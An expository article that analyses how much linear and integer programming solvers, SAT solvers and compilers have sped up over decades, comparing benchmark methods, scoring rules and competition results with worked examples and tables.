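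In 2013, Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling measured how much the main components of CPLEX 12.5 mattered by turning each one off. According to *PaPILO* (2022), a paper on an open-source presolve library, CPLEX without presolve was 11 times slower on models that took at least 10 seconds. Achterberg and other colleagues later found that Gurobi was 9 times slower without presolve. An older test by Bixby and Rothberg had found a slowdown of about 10 times, and only cutting planes mattered more.

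The tests measure what presolve adds to a solver that already has everything else, so they don't show that presolve made integer programming ten times faster over the years. If two techniques depend on each other, as in the shelf example, turning off either one removes the benefit of both, and multiplying the losses counts that benefit twice. The tests can also understate a technique's contribution, because other components can do part of the work of a missing one. In the crate problem, either presolve or a later cutting plane can round the weight limit and make the problem trivial, so turning off just one of them would show no loss.

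The open-source solver SCIP has its own presolve routines and can also call PaPILO, and the two overlap. Turning off PaPILO alone slows SCIP by only 6%, much less than turning off all presolve does.

### Three tests of CPLEX

Koch and colleagues summarize three earlier comparisons between versions of CPLEX. The yearly rates follow from the average speedups:

| Versions | Models | Average speedup | Speedup on hard models | Yearly rate |
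|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 11.0 (1991–2007) | 1,734 | 67.9 | not given | 30% |
| 5.0 to 8.0 (1997–2002) | 758 | about 12 | 528 | 64% |
| 8.0 to 12.5 (2002–2012) | 2,928 | 4.71 | up to 78.6 | 17% |

Andrea Lodi published the comparison that starts in 1991, Bixby and four co-authors published the one that starts in 1997, and Achterberg and Wunderling published the one that starts in 2002. All three averages are geometric means.

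The factor of 528 applies to models that took CPLEX 5.0 more than 27 hours. These were the models that customers most needed to solve faster, but selecting them this way exaggerates the speedup. Running times vary a lot at random, so the old version's slowest runs include some that were slow only by chance. Selecting the new version's slowest runs would understate the speedup for the same reason.

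The time limit probably made the measured average speedup of 4.71 too low. CPLEX 8.0 reached the 10,000-second limit on 732 of the 2,928 models, while CPLEX 12.5 reached it on only 87.

### Why one test gave both 68 and 29,000

In late 2007, Bixby ran every version of CPLEX from 1.2 to 11.0 on identical computers, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per model. He reports a total speedup factor of more than 29,000 in his 2012 history of the subject, and his later slides give 29,530. This is over 400 times Lodi's figure for the speedup from version 1.2 to 11.0. The history mentions 1,892 models, but the slides give 1,852, as does Lodi's study. Lodi also used the same time limit, so both estimates almost certainly come from the same runs.

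The difference is in the scoring. Lodi compared the first version directly with the last. Bixby compared each version with the next one, using only models that at least one of the two had solved, and then multiplied the eleven results. A made-up example with a limit of 1,000 seconds shows why this gives a larger number:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 s | 10 s | 1 s |
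| Model B | over 1,000 s | over 1,000 s | 10 s |

Version 3 is 100 times faster than version 1 on model A and at least 100 times faster on model B, so comparing them directly gives an average speedup of 100. Multiplying the speedups between successive versions gives a different result. Neither version 1 nor version 2 solves B, so only A counts between them, and the speedup is 10. From version 2 to version 3, the speedups are 10 on A and 100 on B, with a geometric mean of 32. The product is 316. If B had been counted as unchanged between versions 1 and 2, the average for that step would have been 3.2 and the product 100, the same as in the direct comparison.

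In general, if every unsolved run counts as the time limit, then

direct speedup = g₁^s₁ × g₂^s₂ × … × g₁₁^s₁₁

Here each g is the speedup from one version to the next, and each s is the share of all the models that went into measuring it. Multiplying the steps as Bixby did amounts to setting every s to 1. In Lodi's study, CPLEX 1.2 solved 15.0% of the 1,852 models and CPLEX 11.0 solved 67.1%. Using the midpoint, 41%, for every s gives 29,530^0.41, or 68. Such a close match must be partly luck, since the real shares varied from step to step, but the scoring rule seems to explain the whole gap. This explanation also requires Lodi's average to include models that neither version solved, and it must have, because 67.1% of 1,852 is only about 1,243 models, well short of his 1,734.

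Neither number is the true speedup. Lodi's 67.9 is too low, because CPLEX 1.2 failed on most of the models and nobody knows how long it would have needed. The chained figure of 29,530, which Bixby described as "projected", assumes that the speedups on models near the limit of what solvers could do in each period apply to all other models. If it were right, a typical model that CPLEX 11.0 solves in a minute would take CPLEX 1.2 about 20 days.

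Later totals build on the same chain. In a chart of CPLEX's progress up to version 12.2, Koch, Achterberg and colleagues (2010), in *MIPLIB 2010*, reached 55,000, or about 100 million with faster machines included. They also warned that developers tend to tune solvers to models already known to be solvable. Some of the progress is clear without any averaging, however. When the 2003 edition of the library came out, 35 of its 60 problems had no known optimal solution, and by the end of 2010 only four were left. (These solutions also benefited from faster computers.)

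The choice between 67.9 and 29,530 affects the comparison with hardware. Bixby's 2015 slides extend the chain to Gurobi, for a total speedup of 1.1 million, or a factor of 1.8 a year since 1991. He concludes that a modern solver on a 1991 computer would be about 400 times faster than a 1991 solver on a modern computer, which implies that hardware improved by a factor of about 2,800. With Lodi's 67.9 in place of 29,530, the algorithmic total falls to about 2,600, roughly equal to the hardware improvement. The factor of 400 is therefore not a measurement, although algorithms probably did contribute more than hardware, since 67.9 is a lower bound.

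### The backlog in CPLEX 6.5

The largest speedup in the chain came with CPLEX 6.5, which Bixby dates to 1998. It was more than ten times faster than CPLEX 6.0. The next largest speedup, a factor of nearly 5.5, came with CPLEX 3.0 in 1994, when the dual simplex method matured.

Bixby's explanation is that vendors of commercial solvers had ignored about thirty years of research. George Dantzig and two colleagues had used cutting planes in 1954 to find the shortest tour of 42 cities. In 1983, Crowder, Johnson and Padberg added cutting planes and presolve to IBM's commercial solver and solved real problems that had seemed intractable. Van Roy and Wolsey did the same with another commercial solver, SCICONIC, in 1987. But the vendors did not adopt these methods. Their products became faster only through better computers and better LP code, and the basic MILP algorithms remained those of the 1970s.

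For version 6.5, the CPLEX team set out to include as many of the published ideas as possible. Bixby's slides list several families of cutting planes, a dozen heuristics that run before any branching, presolve at individual nodes, and better rules for choosing where to branch. He argues that users could, for the first time, solve a large share of real problems with default settings.

One of his examples is a weekly production and delivery plan. The full model was too hard at first, so the modellers fixed part of the schedule by hand and optimized the rest. CPLEX 5.0 needed 489,870 nodes and almost an hour for this reduced problem. CPLEX 11.0 added 215 cuts and finished in 12 nodes and 0.63 seconds. It could also solve the original model in 100 seconds, and the resulting plan was 20% better. Some of the benefit of faster solvers therefore came from using more realistic models, and speedup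 ratios do not measure that benefit.

The ideas in the backlog were partly ready to program, since researchers had twice shown cutting planes working inside commercial products. But most of the old solvers were closed systems that outsiders could not easily extend. Researchers also thought Gomory's cuts were useless in practice until Egon Balas and colleagues revisited them in the 1990s. And cutting planes need an LP solver that can quickly repair its answer after each new constraint, which the dual simplex method could do reliably only from about 1994.

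The jump also makes it harder to compare progress with research effort. Dating the gains by release places a large part of them in 1998, although much of the research was decades older. Developers could also use that backlog of research only once. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios count equally, CPLEX 6.5 accounts for at least 22% of the progress in Bixby's chain. The direct comparison of CPLEX 5.0 with 8.0 spans the same release and found a total speedup of about twelvefold. If version 6.5 alone contributed a factor of ten, the other releases of those five years added almost nothing. More likely, the direct comparison understates the later gains or the chain overstates the gain from 6.5.

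### Fiftyfold, and the problems that old solvers couldn't finish

For MILP, Koch and colleagues used the same design as for LP, with CPLEX and Xpress in the old group and Gurobi added to the new one. Of 339 problems from three editions of MIPLIB, both groups solved 105 within 24 hours. The new group was about 50 times faster on these. Even the slowest problem that the old group could finish in a day took the new group less than three minutes.

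The 50-fold speedup leaves out 149 of the 240 problems in MIPLIB 2017, which no old solver could finish within a day, even on the modern computer. Together, the new solvers solved these in a geometric mean of 104 seconds, and 123 of them in under ten minutes. All three new solvers succeeded on 105 of the 149, so the result does not depend on a single product. The paper gives 156 instead of 149 in one place, but 149 matches its figure of 62%.

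Part of this contrast reflects the benchmark's bias towards problems that modern solvers can finish. But the gap is real, and more computing time would have done little to close it. The old group took between 2 and 24 hours on only 14 problems, so a computer twelve times faster would have brought only those 14 within a two-hour limit.

It is tempting to combine the solved and unsolved problems into a single speedup. The authors tried this on MIPLIB 2017 to show how unreliable it is:

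| How an unsolved run counts | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The time limit itself | 37 | 335 |
| Ten times the limit (PAR-10) | 226 | 1,647 |
| One hundred times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

All six numbers describe the same solvers on the same benchmark. Over 20 years, they amount to speedups of 20% to 57% a year. In a geometric mean, raising the penalty tenfold multiplies the result by 10^s, where s is the share of problems that the old solvers failed to finish. With the 24-hour limit, each step down the column multiplies the speedup by 4.9, so s is about 69%. This is somewhat more than 62%, presumably because the score excludes problems that were trivial or that the new solvers couldn't finish either. Koch and colleagues sensibly report the 50-fold speedup and the 149 newly solvable problems separately.

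New solvers are also more predictable. In tests that shuffled the rows and columns of each problem ten times, the size of the search tree varied about half as much with the new solvers as with the old ones on a single processor core. A planner who needs an answer every morning may value this predictability as much as a higher average speed.

### Gurobi's figures up to 2026

Gurobi's first version, released in 2009, was about as fast as CPLEX 11.0 in Mittelmann's public tests. In his 2015 slides, Bixby lists speedups of between 1.3 and 2.4 times for each major release up to version 6.0 and 1.4 times for version 6.5, which multiply to 38.6. The measured speedup depends on the test set, even within one company. Bixby's 2012 history puts the speedup from version 1.0 to 5.0 at 16.2 times, while his 2015 slides put it at 12.8.

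The company's more recent totals, measured from version 1.1, range from 80 to 92, on test sets that changed between charts. They are only about twice the 2015 total, but the two series don't measure quite the same thing, because the company's library tends to gain harder models as customers attempt them and to lose easy ones.

Gurobi claims an 8.2% speedup on MILP for version 13.0 and 26% for version 14.0. Together these make 36% over two years, or about 17% a year, a little below the 22% a year that Koch and colleagues found for 2001 to 2020. The Gurobi figures are the vendor's own claims, based on private customer models.

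Independent benchmarks exist, but none seem to compare versions 13.0 and 14.0 with their predecessors. In his 2019 talk *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, Mittelmann says he chose all the test problems himself at first and later relied on shared libraries such as MIPLIB. He has archived his results since 2002 so that others can follow progress over time. He puts the historic speedup of MILP at a trillion, which presumably includes faster computers. The study by Koch and colleagues is the closest thing to an outside check on the vendors, although one of its four authors worked for the company that makes Xpress.

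Figures from a competitor suggest how developers achieve gains of this size. IBM (2020) tested CPLEX 12.10 against 12.9 on a library of 5,118 models. The new version was 5% faster on models that took more than a second, 8% faster on those over 10 seconds, and 10% faster on those over 100. One improvement, a better rule for restarting the search, made the models it affected 12% faster, but it affected only 7% of models, so it added less than 1% overall. Koch and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field, with each new idea helping a smaller share of problems than earlier ones.

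## Have SAT solvers kept getting faster?

Given the same computer and time limit, today's SAT solvers solve far more problems than those of twenty years ago. Researchers disagree about whether any single improvement since the mid-2000s was a breakthrough. Most of the evidence is counts of solved problems, which are harder to interpret than the running times available for linear and integer programming.

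### Backtracking search

A SAT solver has to guess. Take this formula, with seven variables and six clauses:

1. (not a or not d or e)
2. (not d or f)
3. (not e or not f)
4. (not a or d or g)
5. (not a or d or not g)
6. (b or c)

A clause is made up of literals, each of which is a variable, such as d, or its opposite, not d. A solution must make at least one literal in every clause true.

Backtracking search sets one variable at a time, here in alphabetical order and trying true first. After each guess, the solver applies unit propagation, the rule that if all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true. Setting a, b and c to true forces nothing. Setting d to true forces f to be true through clause 2 and e through clause 1. Clause 3 then fails, because e and f can't both be true. The solver undoes its last guess and sets d to false. Clause 4 now forces g to be true,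 and clause 5 fails.

Neither value of d works, so the solver goes back one more step, sets c to false and runs into the same two conflicts. It then sets b to false, which forces c to be true through clause 6, and hits both conflicts a third time. It sets a to false only after these six conflicts, and then quickly finds a solution. Changing b and c wasted time because neither appears in the first five clauses.

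### Learning from conflicts

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) avoids this waste by tracing each conflict back to its causes. In the first conflict, clause 3 failed because e and f were both true. Clause 1 had forced e because a and d were true, and clause 2 had forced f because d was true. So a and d can't both be true, whatever the values of b and c. The solver adds this as a new clause, (not a or not d).

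The solver then jumps back past c and b to the point where it had set only a. The new clause immediately forces d to be false, clause 4 forces g to be true, and clause 5 fails. This conflict depends on only one guess, a, so the solver learns that a must be false. This takes two conflicts instead of six. With twenty irrelevant variables between a and d, all free to take either value, plain backtracking would hit about two million conflicts, while clause learning would still need only two.

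CDCL still far outperforms plain backtracking on real problems, which are less tidy. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers of both kinds in the same style, without special programming tricks. Fichte and colleagues ran them on 200 problems on a modern machine, with a limit of 15 minutes each. Plain backtracking solved 4 problems and CDCL solved 98. Simplifying each formula first raised these totals to 45 and 104.

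### From GRASP to Kissat

GRASP, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah developed in the mid-1990s, introduced clause learning. According to *The SAT Museum*, a history and comparison of solvers by Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), GRASP's method of choosing the next variable was very slow. At each step, it tried to satisfy as many clauses as possible, which took a lot of counting.

Chaff (2001) made each step much faster. It watches only two literals in each clause. As long as neither is false, the clause can't force a variable's value, so the solver can ignore it. For example, if it watches "not d" and "e" in clause 1, it can set a without looking at that clause. Chaff also gives each variable an activity score, which rises when the variable is involved in a conflict and then gradually fades. It next guesses a value for the unset variable with the highest score. In the example,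 the first conflict would raise the scores of a and d but not b and c.

MiniSat (2003) was a compact program that left out features its authors considered redundant. It also shortened learned clauses by removing unnecessary literals. In 2005, MiniSat combined with a preprocessor, SatELite, won the annual SAT Competition by a wide margin. SatELite removes a variable by combining the clauses that contain it, provided this doesn't increase the number of clauses. In the example, removing e, f and g leaves three clauses: (not a or not d), (not a or d) and (b or c). Together, the first two imply that a must be false.

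Glucose, which won in 2011 and 2012, introduced a better way to choose which learned clauses to keep. A solver can learn millions of clauses, and checking them all would slow down unit propagation. Glucose counts how many separate guesses a clause's literals depend on. For (not a or not d), the count is two, one for a and one for d. Clauses with low counts tend to be useful again, so Glucose deletes those with high counts.

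Kissat (2020) makes heavy use of simplification during the search, which an earlier winner, PrecoSAT, introduced in 2009. Kissat has fewer simplification techniques than its predecessor, CaDiCaL, but runs them more aggressively. It also includes local search, which gives every variable a value and then flips the values one at a time to reduce the number of false clauses. Local search can find a solution but can't prove that none exists.

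### New solvers on an old computer

In the Time Leap Challenge, Fichte and colleagues compared new solvers on their 1999 computer, a 467 MHz Pentium III, with old solvers on their 2019 computer, an Intel Xeon running at up to 3 GHz.

Choosing the problems was difficult. A modern solver finished nearly all of a well-known 1992–93 collection in under a second each, while many recent competition problems were too large for the old machine. The researchers settled on 200 problems from competitions in 2009 and 2012, roughly the middle of the period, with a limit of 900 seconds each. These are the numbers solved:

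| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff, a version of Chaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Old solvers, virtual best | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| New solvers, virtual best | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers averaged 94 on the old computer, against 80 for the old solvers on the new one. They also win eight of the nine possible pairings. (The paper gives them only seven, apparently because it misses one of MapleSAT's two wins.)

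The tie between the two virtual best solvers may depend on GRASP, whose results look odd. It solved more problems than zChaff on both machines, but in the SAT Museum's tests Chaff solved more than GRASP on every problem set. The difference could come from the choice of problems or the version of the program. But Fichte and colleagues also did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct, so some of GRASP's 76 could be wrong. If so, the old team's total of 124 would be too high, and the new solvers would probably win by this measure as well.

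Better hardware and better software helped most when combined. The old solvers solved an average of 53 problems on the old computer. The new computer alone raised the average by 27 and the new solvers alone by 41, but both together raised it by 138.

This result is a count of solved problems, which doesn't give a speedup factor by itself. The same change of computer added 56 problems to siege's total and only 3 to GRASP's, so a given increase in speed doesn't add a fixed number of solved problems. These counts are therefore not enough evidence for the doubling time of about two years that economists assign to SAT.

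### The SAT Museum

Biere and colleagues set up the SAT Museum partly to answer a claim by Sakallah and Marques-Silva, the developers of GRASP. They quote Marques-Silva in a 2019 talk and Sakallah in a 2023 talk as saying that there had been "no major performance breakthrough" in SAT solving for close to two decades.

The museum collects past competition winners and a few other historic solvers. Its curators patched the old source code so that modern compilers would accept it, which took nearly 10,000 lines of patches, and ran everything on identical 2016 processors. Each solver had 5,000 seconds and up to 127 gigabytes of memory per problem, far more than in the Time Leap Challenge. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, added more problem sets, including one of 5,355 problems from the competition's 2022 anniversary track. Here are some of their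 counts:

| Solver | 2002 set (100 problems) | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | 2 | 19 | 14 | 831 |
| GRASP (1997) | 3 | 35 | 7 | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | 32 | 103 | 47 | 1,715 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 67 | 193 | 190 | 3,027 |
| Glucose (2011) | 75 | 212 | 191 | 3,214 |
| MapleSAT (2016) | 74 | 217 | 237 | 3,570 |
| Kissat (2020) | 80 | 242 | 276 | 3,886 |
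| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 80 | 249 | 281 | 3,930 |

Solvers continued to improve after the mid-2000s. On the 2022 set, Kissat solved 86 more problems than the 2008 version of MiniSat. Clause learning alone helped little. GRASP, which used it, solved fewer of the anniversary problems than Boehm1, a plain backtracking solver, and the big improvement came with Chaff.

These counts don't give a speedup factor either. The competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, which counts each unsolved problem as twice the time limit. On the anniversary set, MiniSat's PAR-2 total is only 1.6 times that of the best version of Kissat. Unsolved problems make up most of both totals, so this ratio is a poor measure of speed on problems that both can solve.

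The SAT researcher Laurent Simon had objected that recent competitions might select problems that favour new solvers, and suggested that the 2011 set might not show the same progress. Biere and colleagues argue that their results refute this. A simple check supports them. On the 2011 set, the 2022 winner's net gain over the 2011 version of Glucose was 42% of the problems Glucose had failed on. For the five sets from 2019 to 2023, the same figure ranges from 29% to 53%. On the sets from 2002 and 2004 it is a little over 20%, perhaps because the problems still unsolved there are exceptionally hard.

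Recent progress has been much greater on problems that have a solution. Kissat in 2020 solved 416 more problems from the anniversary set than Lingeling, the 2014 winner. Of that increase, 322 were satisfiable and 94 were unsatisfiable. The difference matters to chip designers because a SAT solver checks a circuit by searching for an input that makes it fail. If the circuit is correct, no such input exists, and the solver has to prove that the problem is unsatisfiable.

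### Tuning to the competition

Developers test new ideas on the problems of previous competitions. The 2022 winner, for example, is a modified version of the 2021 winner, and its developers had access to the 2021 problems. Biere and colleagues deal with this by running every solver on several years' problems and reporting each year separately. Here are the winners from 2020 to 2023 and a new version of Kissat from 2024:

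| Solver | 2020 set | 2021 set | 2022 set | 2023 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissat (2020) | 248 | 276 | 276 | 220 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 271 | 284 | 284 | 223 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 277 | 290 | 281 | 232 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | – | – | 272 | 285 |
| New Kissat (2024) | – | – | 301 | 290 |

The 2021 winner solved 23 more problems than its predecessor on the 2020 set, which its developers could have used for testing. On the three later sets, which they couldn't have seen, it solved only 8, 8 and 3 more. The 2022 winner did slightly worse than the 2021 winner on the 2022 set, at least on the museum's computers. A year's progress therefore seems to have added around 2% or less of the problems in an unfamiliar set to the number solved, and measuring progress on old problems can make it look several times larger.

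There is another bias, because teams must submit some of the competition problems themselves. In 2023 several of them submitted hard combinatorial puzzles, such as fitting pigeons into too few holes. The winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, uses a technique that suits these puzzles. It introduces an extra variable when this reduces the number of clauses. For example, with a new variable x, five clauses can replace the six formed by pairing each of a, b and c with each of d and e:

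(not x or a), (not x or b), (not x or c), (x or d), (x or e)

SBVA-CaDiCaL solved 53 more problems than the previous winner on the 2023 set but 9 fewer on the 2022 set. Biere and colleagues ask whether the teams' own submissions had created a large bias. The 2019 version of CaDiCaL solved 256 of the 2023 problems, more than any of the Kissat winners from 2020 to 2022, so the 2023 set seems to have suited the CaDiCaL family anyway.

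The researchers also have an interest in finding that solvers have improved. All four acknowledge that they have organized or entered the SAT Competition, and progress makes the competition look worthwhile. Still, the difference between a 2005 solver and a 2020 solver is far too large for tuning to explain. Kissat solved about twice as many of the 2022 problems as the 2005 version of MiniSat, and neither team had seen those problems.

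### What counts as a breakthrough

*The SAT Museum* quotes Sakallah and Marques-Silva's claim without defining "breakthrough". Given their own work, they may have meant a change as important as clause learning or the improvements in Chaff. By that standard, they have a good case. Chaff, which came four years after GRASP, solved more than twice as many problems on the anniversary set. Solvers since then have more than doubled the count again, but this took about twenty years and the work of many teams.

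Biere and colleagues use a lower standard. They look for jumps in the number of problems solved within a fixed time, and see one every three to five years. The clearest followed the arrival of preprocessing around 2006. They place another somewhere between 2016 and 2020, depending on the problem set, and attribute it to local search, more aggressive variable elimination and better ways of resetting the solver's preferred values. They leave a full analysis of the causes to later work.

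People also disagree because they use the solvers for different things. Many programs call a SAT solver thousands of times on slightly different formulas, and keep the learned clauses from one call to the next. One use is MaxSAT, where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested competition winners from 2016 to 2020 on MaxSAT problems and found no improvement over MiniSat, except on two families of problems. CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin in another such use, finding the variables that have the same value in every solution. Competition results are therefore a poor guide to progress in this kind of work. Kissat doesn't support these repeated calls at all, according to *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025* (Biere, Faller and colleagues, 2025).

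Probably no single advance since the mid-2000s has been as important as Chaff, but many smaller ones have added up to a large improvement on competition problems.

### The competitions of 2024 to 2026

The 2024 version of Kissat was a clear step forward. In the museum's tests, it solved 17 more of the 2022 problems than any previous winner and overtook SBVA-CaDiCaL on the 2023 set. It then won all three categories of the 2024 main track, which is for solvers that use a single processor core. The University of Freiburg team behind Kissat describes the runners-up as "far behind" on its web page *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, even though they were descendants of earlier Kissat versions. The official results in *SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) confirm that Kissat won on satisfiable problems, solving 153 of them.

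The next step was small. The Freiburg team entered essentially the same Kissat in 2025, which allows a direct comparison with the previous winner. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, report these scores for the top two solvers on 400 problems:

| | AE-Kissat-MAB (winner) | Kissat-public (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable problems solved | 173 | 163 |
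| Unsatisfiable problems solved | 154 | 158 |
| Total solved | 327 | 321 |
| PAR-2 score (lower is better) | 2,265 | 2,423 |

If Kissat-public is the 2024 version, the margin over the previous winner was six problems, or 1.5% of the set. If the 2024 version was instead Kissat-sc2025, which finished outside the top three, the margin was probably somewhat larger. The winner's whole advantage came from satisfiable problems, which fits the longer trend.

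The 2025 winner left 73 problems (18%) unsolved. On the museum's computers, the best past winners left 29% of both the 2022 and 2023 sets unsolved. The organizers choose a new mixture of easy and hard problems each year, so the drop doesn't measure progress. The 2025 solvers also had 30 gigabytes of memory, down from 128, and some runs crashed as a result.

The 2026 main-track winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that detects symmetries in a formula. Symmetry can make a solver repeat equivalent work, as when it swaps identical crates in a loading problem. An entry combining the two tools also competed in 2025 but did not reach the top three. People wrote all of these solvers, although language models have since begun to rewrite some SAT solvers.

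The 2026 winner solved 276 problems, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group that competed in the parallel tracks. The report gives neither the total number of problems nor a score for the 2025 winner, so the lower count doesn't mean that solvers became worse. Before the event, the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page announced a set of 300 to 600 problems. If the final set was that size, the winner left between 8% and 54% of the problems unsolved.

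The group's own solver, Mallob, solved 300 problems in the parallel track, which allowed 32 cores and 1,000 seconds, and 301 in the cloud track, which allowed 800 cores and 200 seconds. The cloud track allowed five times as much total processor time, but its shorter deadline made the extra cores harder to use.

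## Do compilers double program speed only every 18 years?

Compilers have improved much more slowly than solvers. Proebsting's law, a half-serious rule from 1998, is that compiler advances double program speed every 18 years, and most tests on C and C++ programs have found that pace or a slower one. Reported speedups of ten or even tens of thousands of times come mainly from replacing an interpreter with a compiler or from rewriting the program.

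### What a compiler does to a short loop

Suppose a shop adds up the cost of 1,000 orders. Order i contains q[i] items, and each item costs a price p plus a delivery charge d:

```
function cost(n, p, d):
    return n × (p + d)

total = 0
for i from 0 to 999:
    total = total + cost(q[i], p, d)
```

With optimization off, the compiler translates this almost literally. On each pass, the program copies three values to where the function expects them, jumps to the function, adds p and d, multiplies, jumps back and updates the total. It also fetches every variable from memory and writes each result back.

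Inlining replaces the call with the body of the function, so the line becomes total = total + q[i] × (p + d). This removes the jumps to and from the function. It also brings p + d into the loop, where the compiler can detect that the sum never changes and calculate it once before the loop starts. Registers are a small set of storage slots inside the processor that are much faster than memory. Register allocation chooses which values to keep in them, and here the total, the counter and p + d all fit.

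Finally, vectorization rewrites the loop to use vector instructions. If the processor can handle eight numbers at a time, the loop needs only 125 passes. Each pass multiplies eight quantities by p + d and adds the results to eight subtotals, which the program combines at the end.

Programmers can choose how much a compiler optimizes their code. In GCC and Clang, the two most widely used C compilers, the setting runs from -O0 (almost no optimization) to -O3. Clang is part of the larger LLVM project.

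### Where the 18 years come from

Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, proposed measuring how much faster some programs run with optimization on than off, and crediting the whole difference to compiler research. *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) describes and carries out this experiment. Proebsting assumed that optimized programs run about 4 times faster and that the research had been going on for about 36 years. That is two doublings in 36 years, or one every 18 years, which is 3.9% a year. He chose these numbers to echo the version of Moore's law that says computers double in speed every 18 months, but he also drew a serious conclusion, that researchers should work less on optimization and more on making programmers productive.

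The calculation assumes that unoptimized code from a modern compiler is as slow as code from before the research began, rather than comparing an old compiler with a new one. Even at -O0, a modern compiler may choose better instructions than the earliest compilers did, in which case the ratio understates the progress. The ratio also doesn't show when the progress happened. For example, if compilers had already doubled program speed by 1970, the second doubling took 28 years.

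Scott used a workstation with a 600 MHz Alpha processor and 320 megabytes of memory. His test programs came from SPEC95, a standard collection for measuring computer speed. Eight, including a Go player, a file compressor and a version of GCC, work mainly with integers. The other nine are scientific programs that mainly do floating-point arithmetic, which handles numbers with fractions. Scott measured the unoptimized speeds himself, averaging three runs. For the optimized speeds, he used the manufacturer's published results for a nearly identical machine, since vendors choose the settings that make their products look best.

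| Programs | Range of ratios | Average ratio | Yearly rate over 45 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer | 2.4 to 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.7% | 26 years |
| Floating-point | 3.5 to 17.3 | 8.1 | 4.8% | 15 years |

The last two columns count from 1955, when Scott says the research began. (His own yearly rates are about a tenth of a percentage point higher, and he gives a doubling time of 16 years for floating-point programs.) Starting in the mid-1960s instead raises the integer rate only to about 3.5%. Scott concluded that the law was probably true, and that integer programs had improved even more slowly than the law implies. Hardware was improving by about 60% a year at the time. Scott also reports that Bill Pugh, another computer scientist, replied that nobody would turn down a speedup of 3.3 times.

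The floating-point result is less reliable than the integer result. Two programs with ratios of about 17 pull up the average, and the geometric mean is only 6.9. Scott also compiled the unoptimized versions with GNU's Fortran compiler, whereas the manufacturer presumably used its own, so the ratio includes any difference between the two compilers. The integer ratio may be too low, because the manufacturer's C compiler made some simple improvements even at -O0.

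A more recent test casts doubt on the method. In *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems*, da Silva, Leite and Pereira (2025) compiled 28 programs from SPEC's 2017 collection with Clang 20.1 and found that the -O3 versions were 2.44 times faster than the -O0 versions. That ratio is smaller than either of Scott's, which by Proebsting's reasoning would mean that compilers had become worse since 2001. It is probably smaller because the programs and processors were different. Modern processors reorder instructions as they run, which can hide some of the waste in unoptimized code. The ratio is a good measure of how much optimization helps on a particular machine, but it doesn't reliably show how compilers have improved over time.

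In the same test, most of the speedup came from basic optimizations. The lowest optimizing level, -O1, gave a speedup of 2.32 times, and the further optimizations in -O2 and -O3 made the programs only about 5% faster than that.

### Old compilers against new ones

Three comparisons did use old and new versions of the same compiler on the same source code:

| Versions | Period | Test programs | Speedup | Approximate doubling time |
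|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 3.2.3 to 4.5.0 | 2003–2010 | 12 integer programs from SPEC2000 | 0.6% to 1.4% per release | 50 to 100 years |
| LLVM 2.7 to 11 | 2010–2020 | 12 algorithms from one library | 13% | 60 years |
| GCC 5 to 14 | 2015–2024 | 1 artificial program | 37% | 20 years |

The LLVM comparison comes from Arseny Kapoulkine's *On Proebsting's Law* (2022). He wanted to start with LLVM 1.0, but it crashed on one of his files, so he used the first release that could compile C++. He built meshoptimizer, an 8,500-line library for processing 3D models, with each compiler and timed the library's algorithms on a model of a dragon. At -O2, the change in running time ranged from a 26% reduction to a 5% increase. The 13% in the table is the geometric mean speedup of his 12 results. Under Proebsting's law, the speedup would have been about 50%.

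Kapoulkine concluded that code became 10 to 20% faster, but the new compiler took 2.2 times as long to build the library at -O2 and produced 24% more machine code. He suggested, half-jokingly, that the law should be a doubling every 50 years, with the interval still growing.

He also warned against drawing broad conclusions from one evening's work on one library. The meshoptimizer code had already been profiled and hand-tuned many times, which leaves less for a compiler to improve. Any tuning with recent compilers would also have favoured LLVM 11. Among algorithms that use vector instructions directly, the simple ones became only 2 to 8% faster, while a more complicated decoder gained 30%, although compiling it at -O3 with the old version removed much of that difference.

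In the GCC 5 to 14 comparison, da Silva and colleagues used a generated program that nobody had tuned. Their generator expands a short string by repeatedly applying a few rules, then translates the result into loops, branches and function calls that manipulate arrays. Between the two versions, the program's running time at -O3 fell by 27%, making it 37% faster, while compiling took about 42% longer. The speedup is close to Proebsting's pace. But one program isn't enough to establish the rate, and generated code like this may contain more waste for a compiler to remove than human-written code does.

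The earlier GCC figures come from *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time*, a draft book section. In seven years, the file compressor gzip became only 2.4% faster, while the copy of GCC in the test set became 11% faster. The gains may have been small because developers had tuned GCC to the SPEC programs for years, so they aimed its new optimizations at other kinds of code. The tests also targeted the Pentium 4 throughout, so they did not measure what later versions gained from newer instructions. Four floating-point programs written in C gained 1.4% per release when compiled as 64-bit code. The estimate for 32-bit code was 12%, but much less certain.

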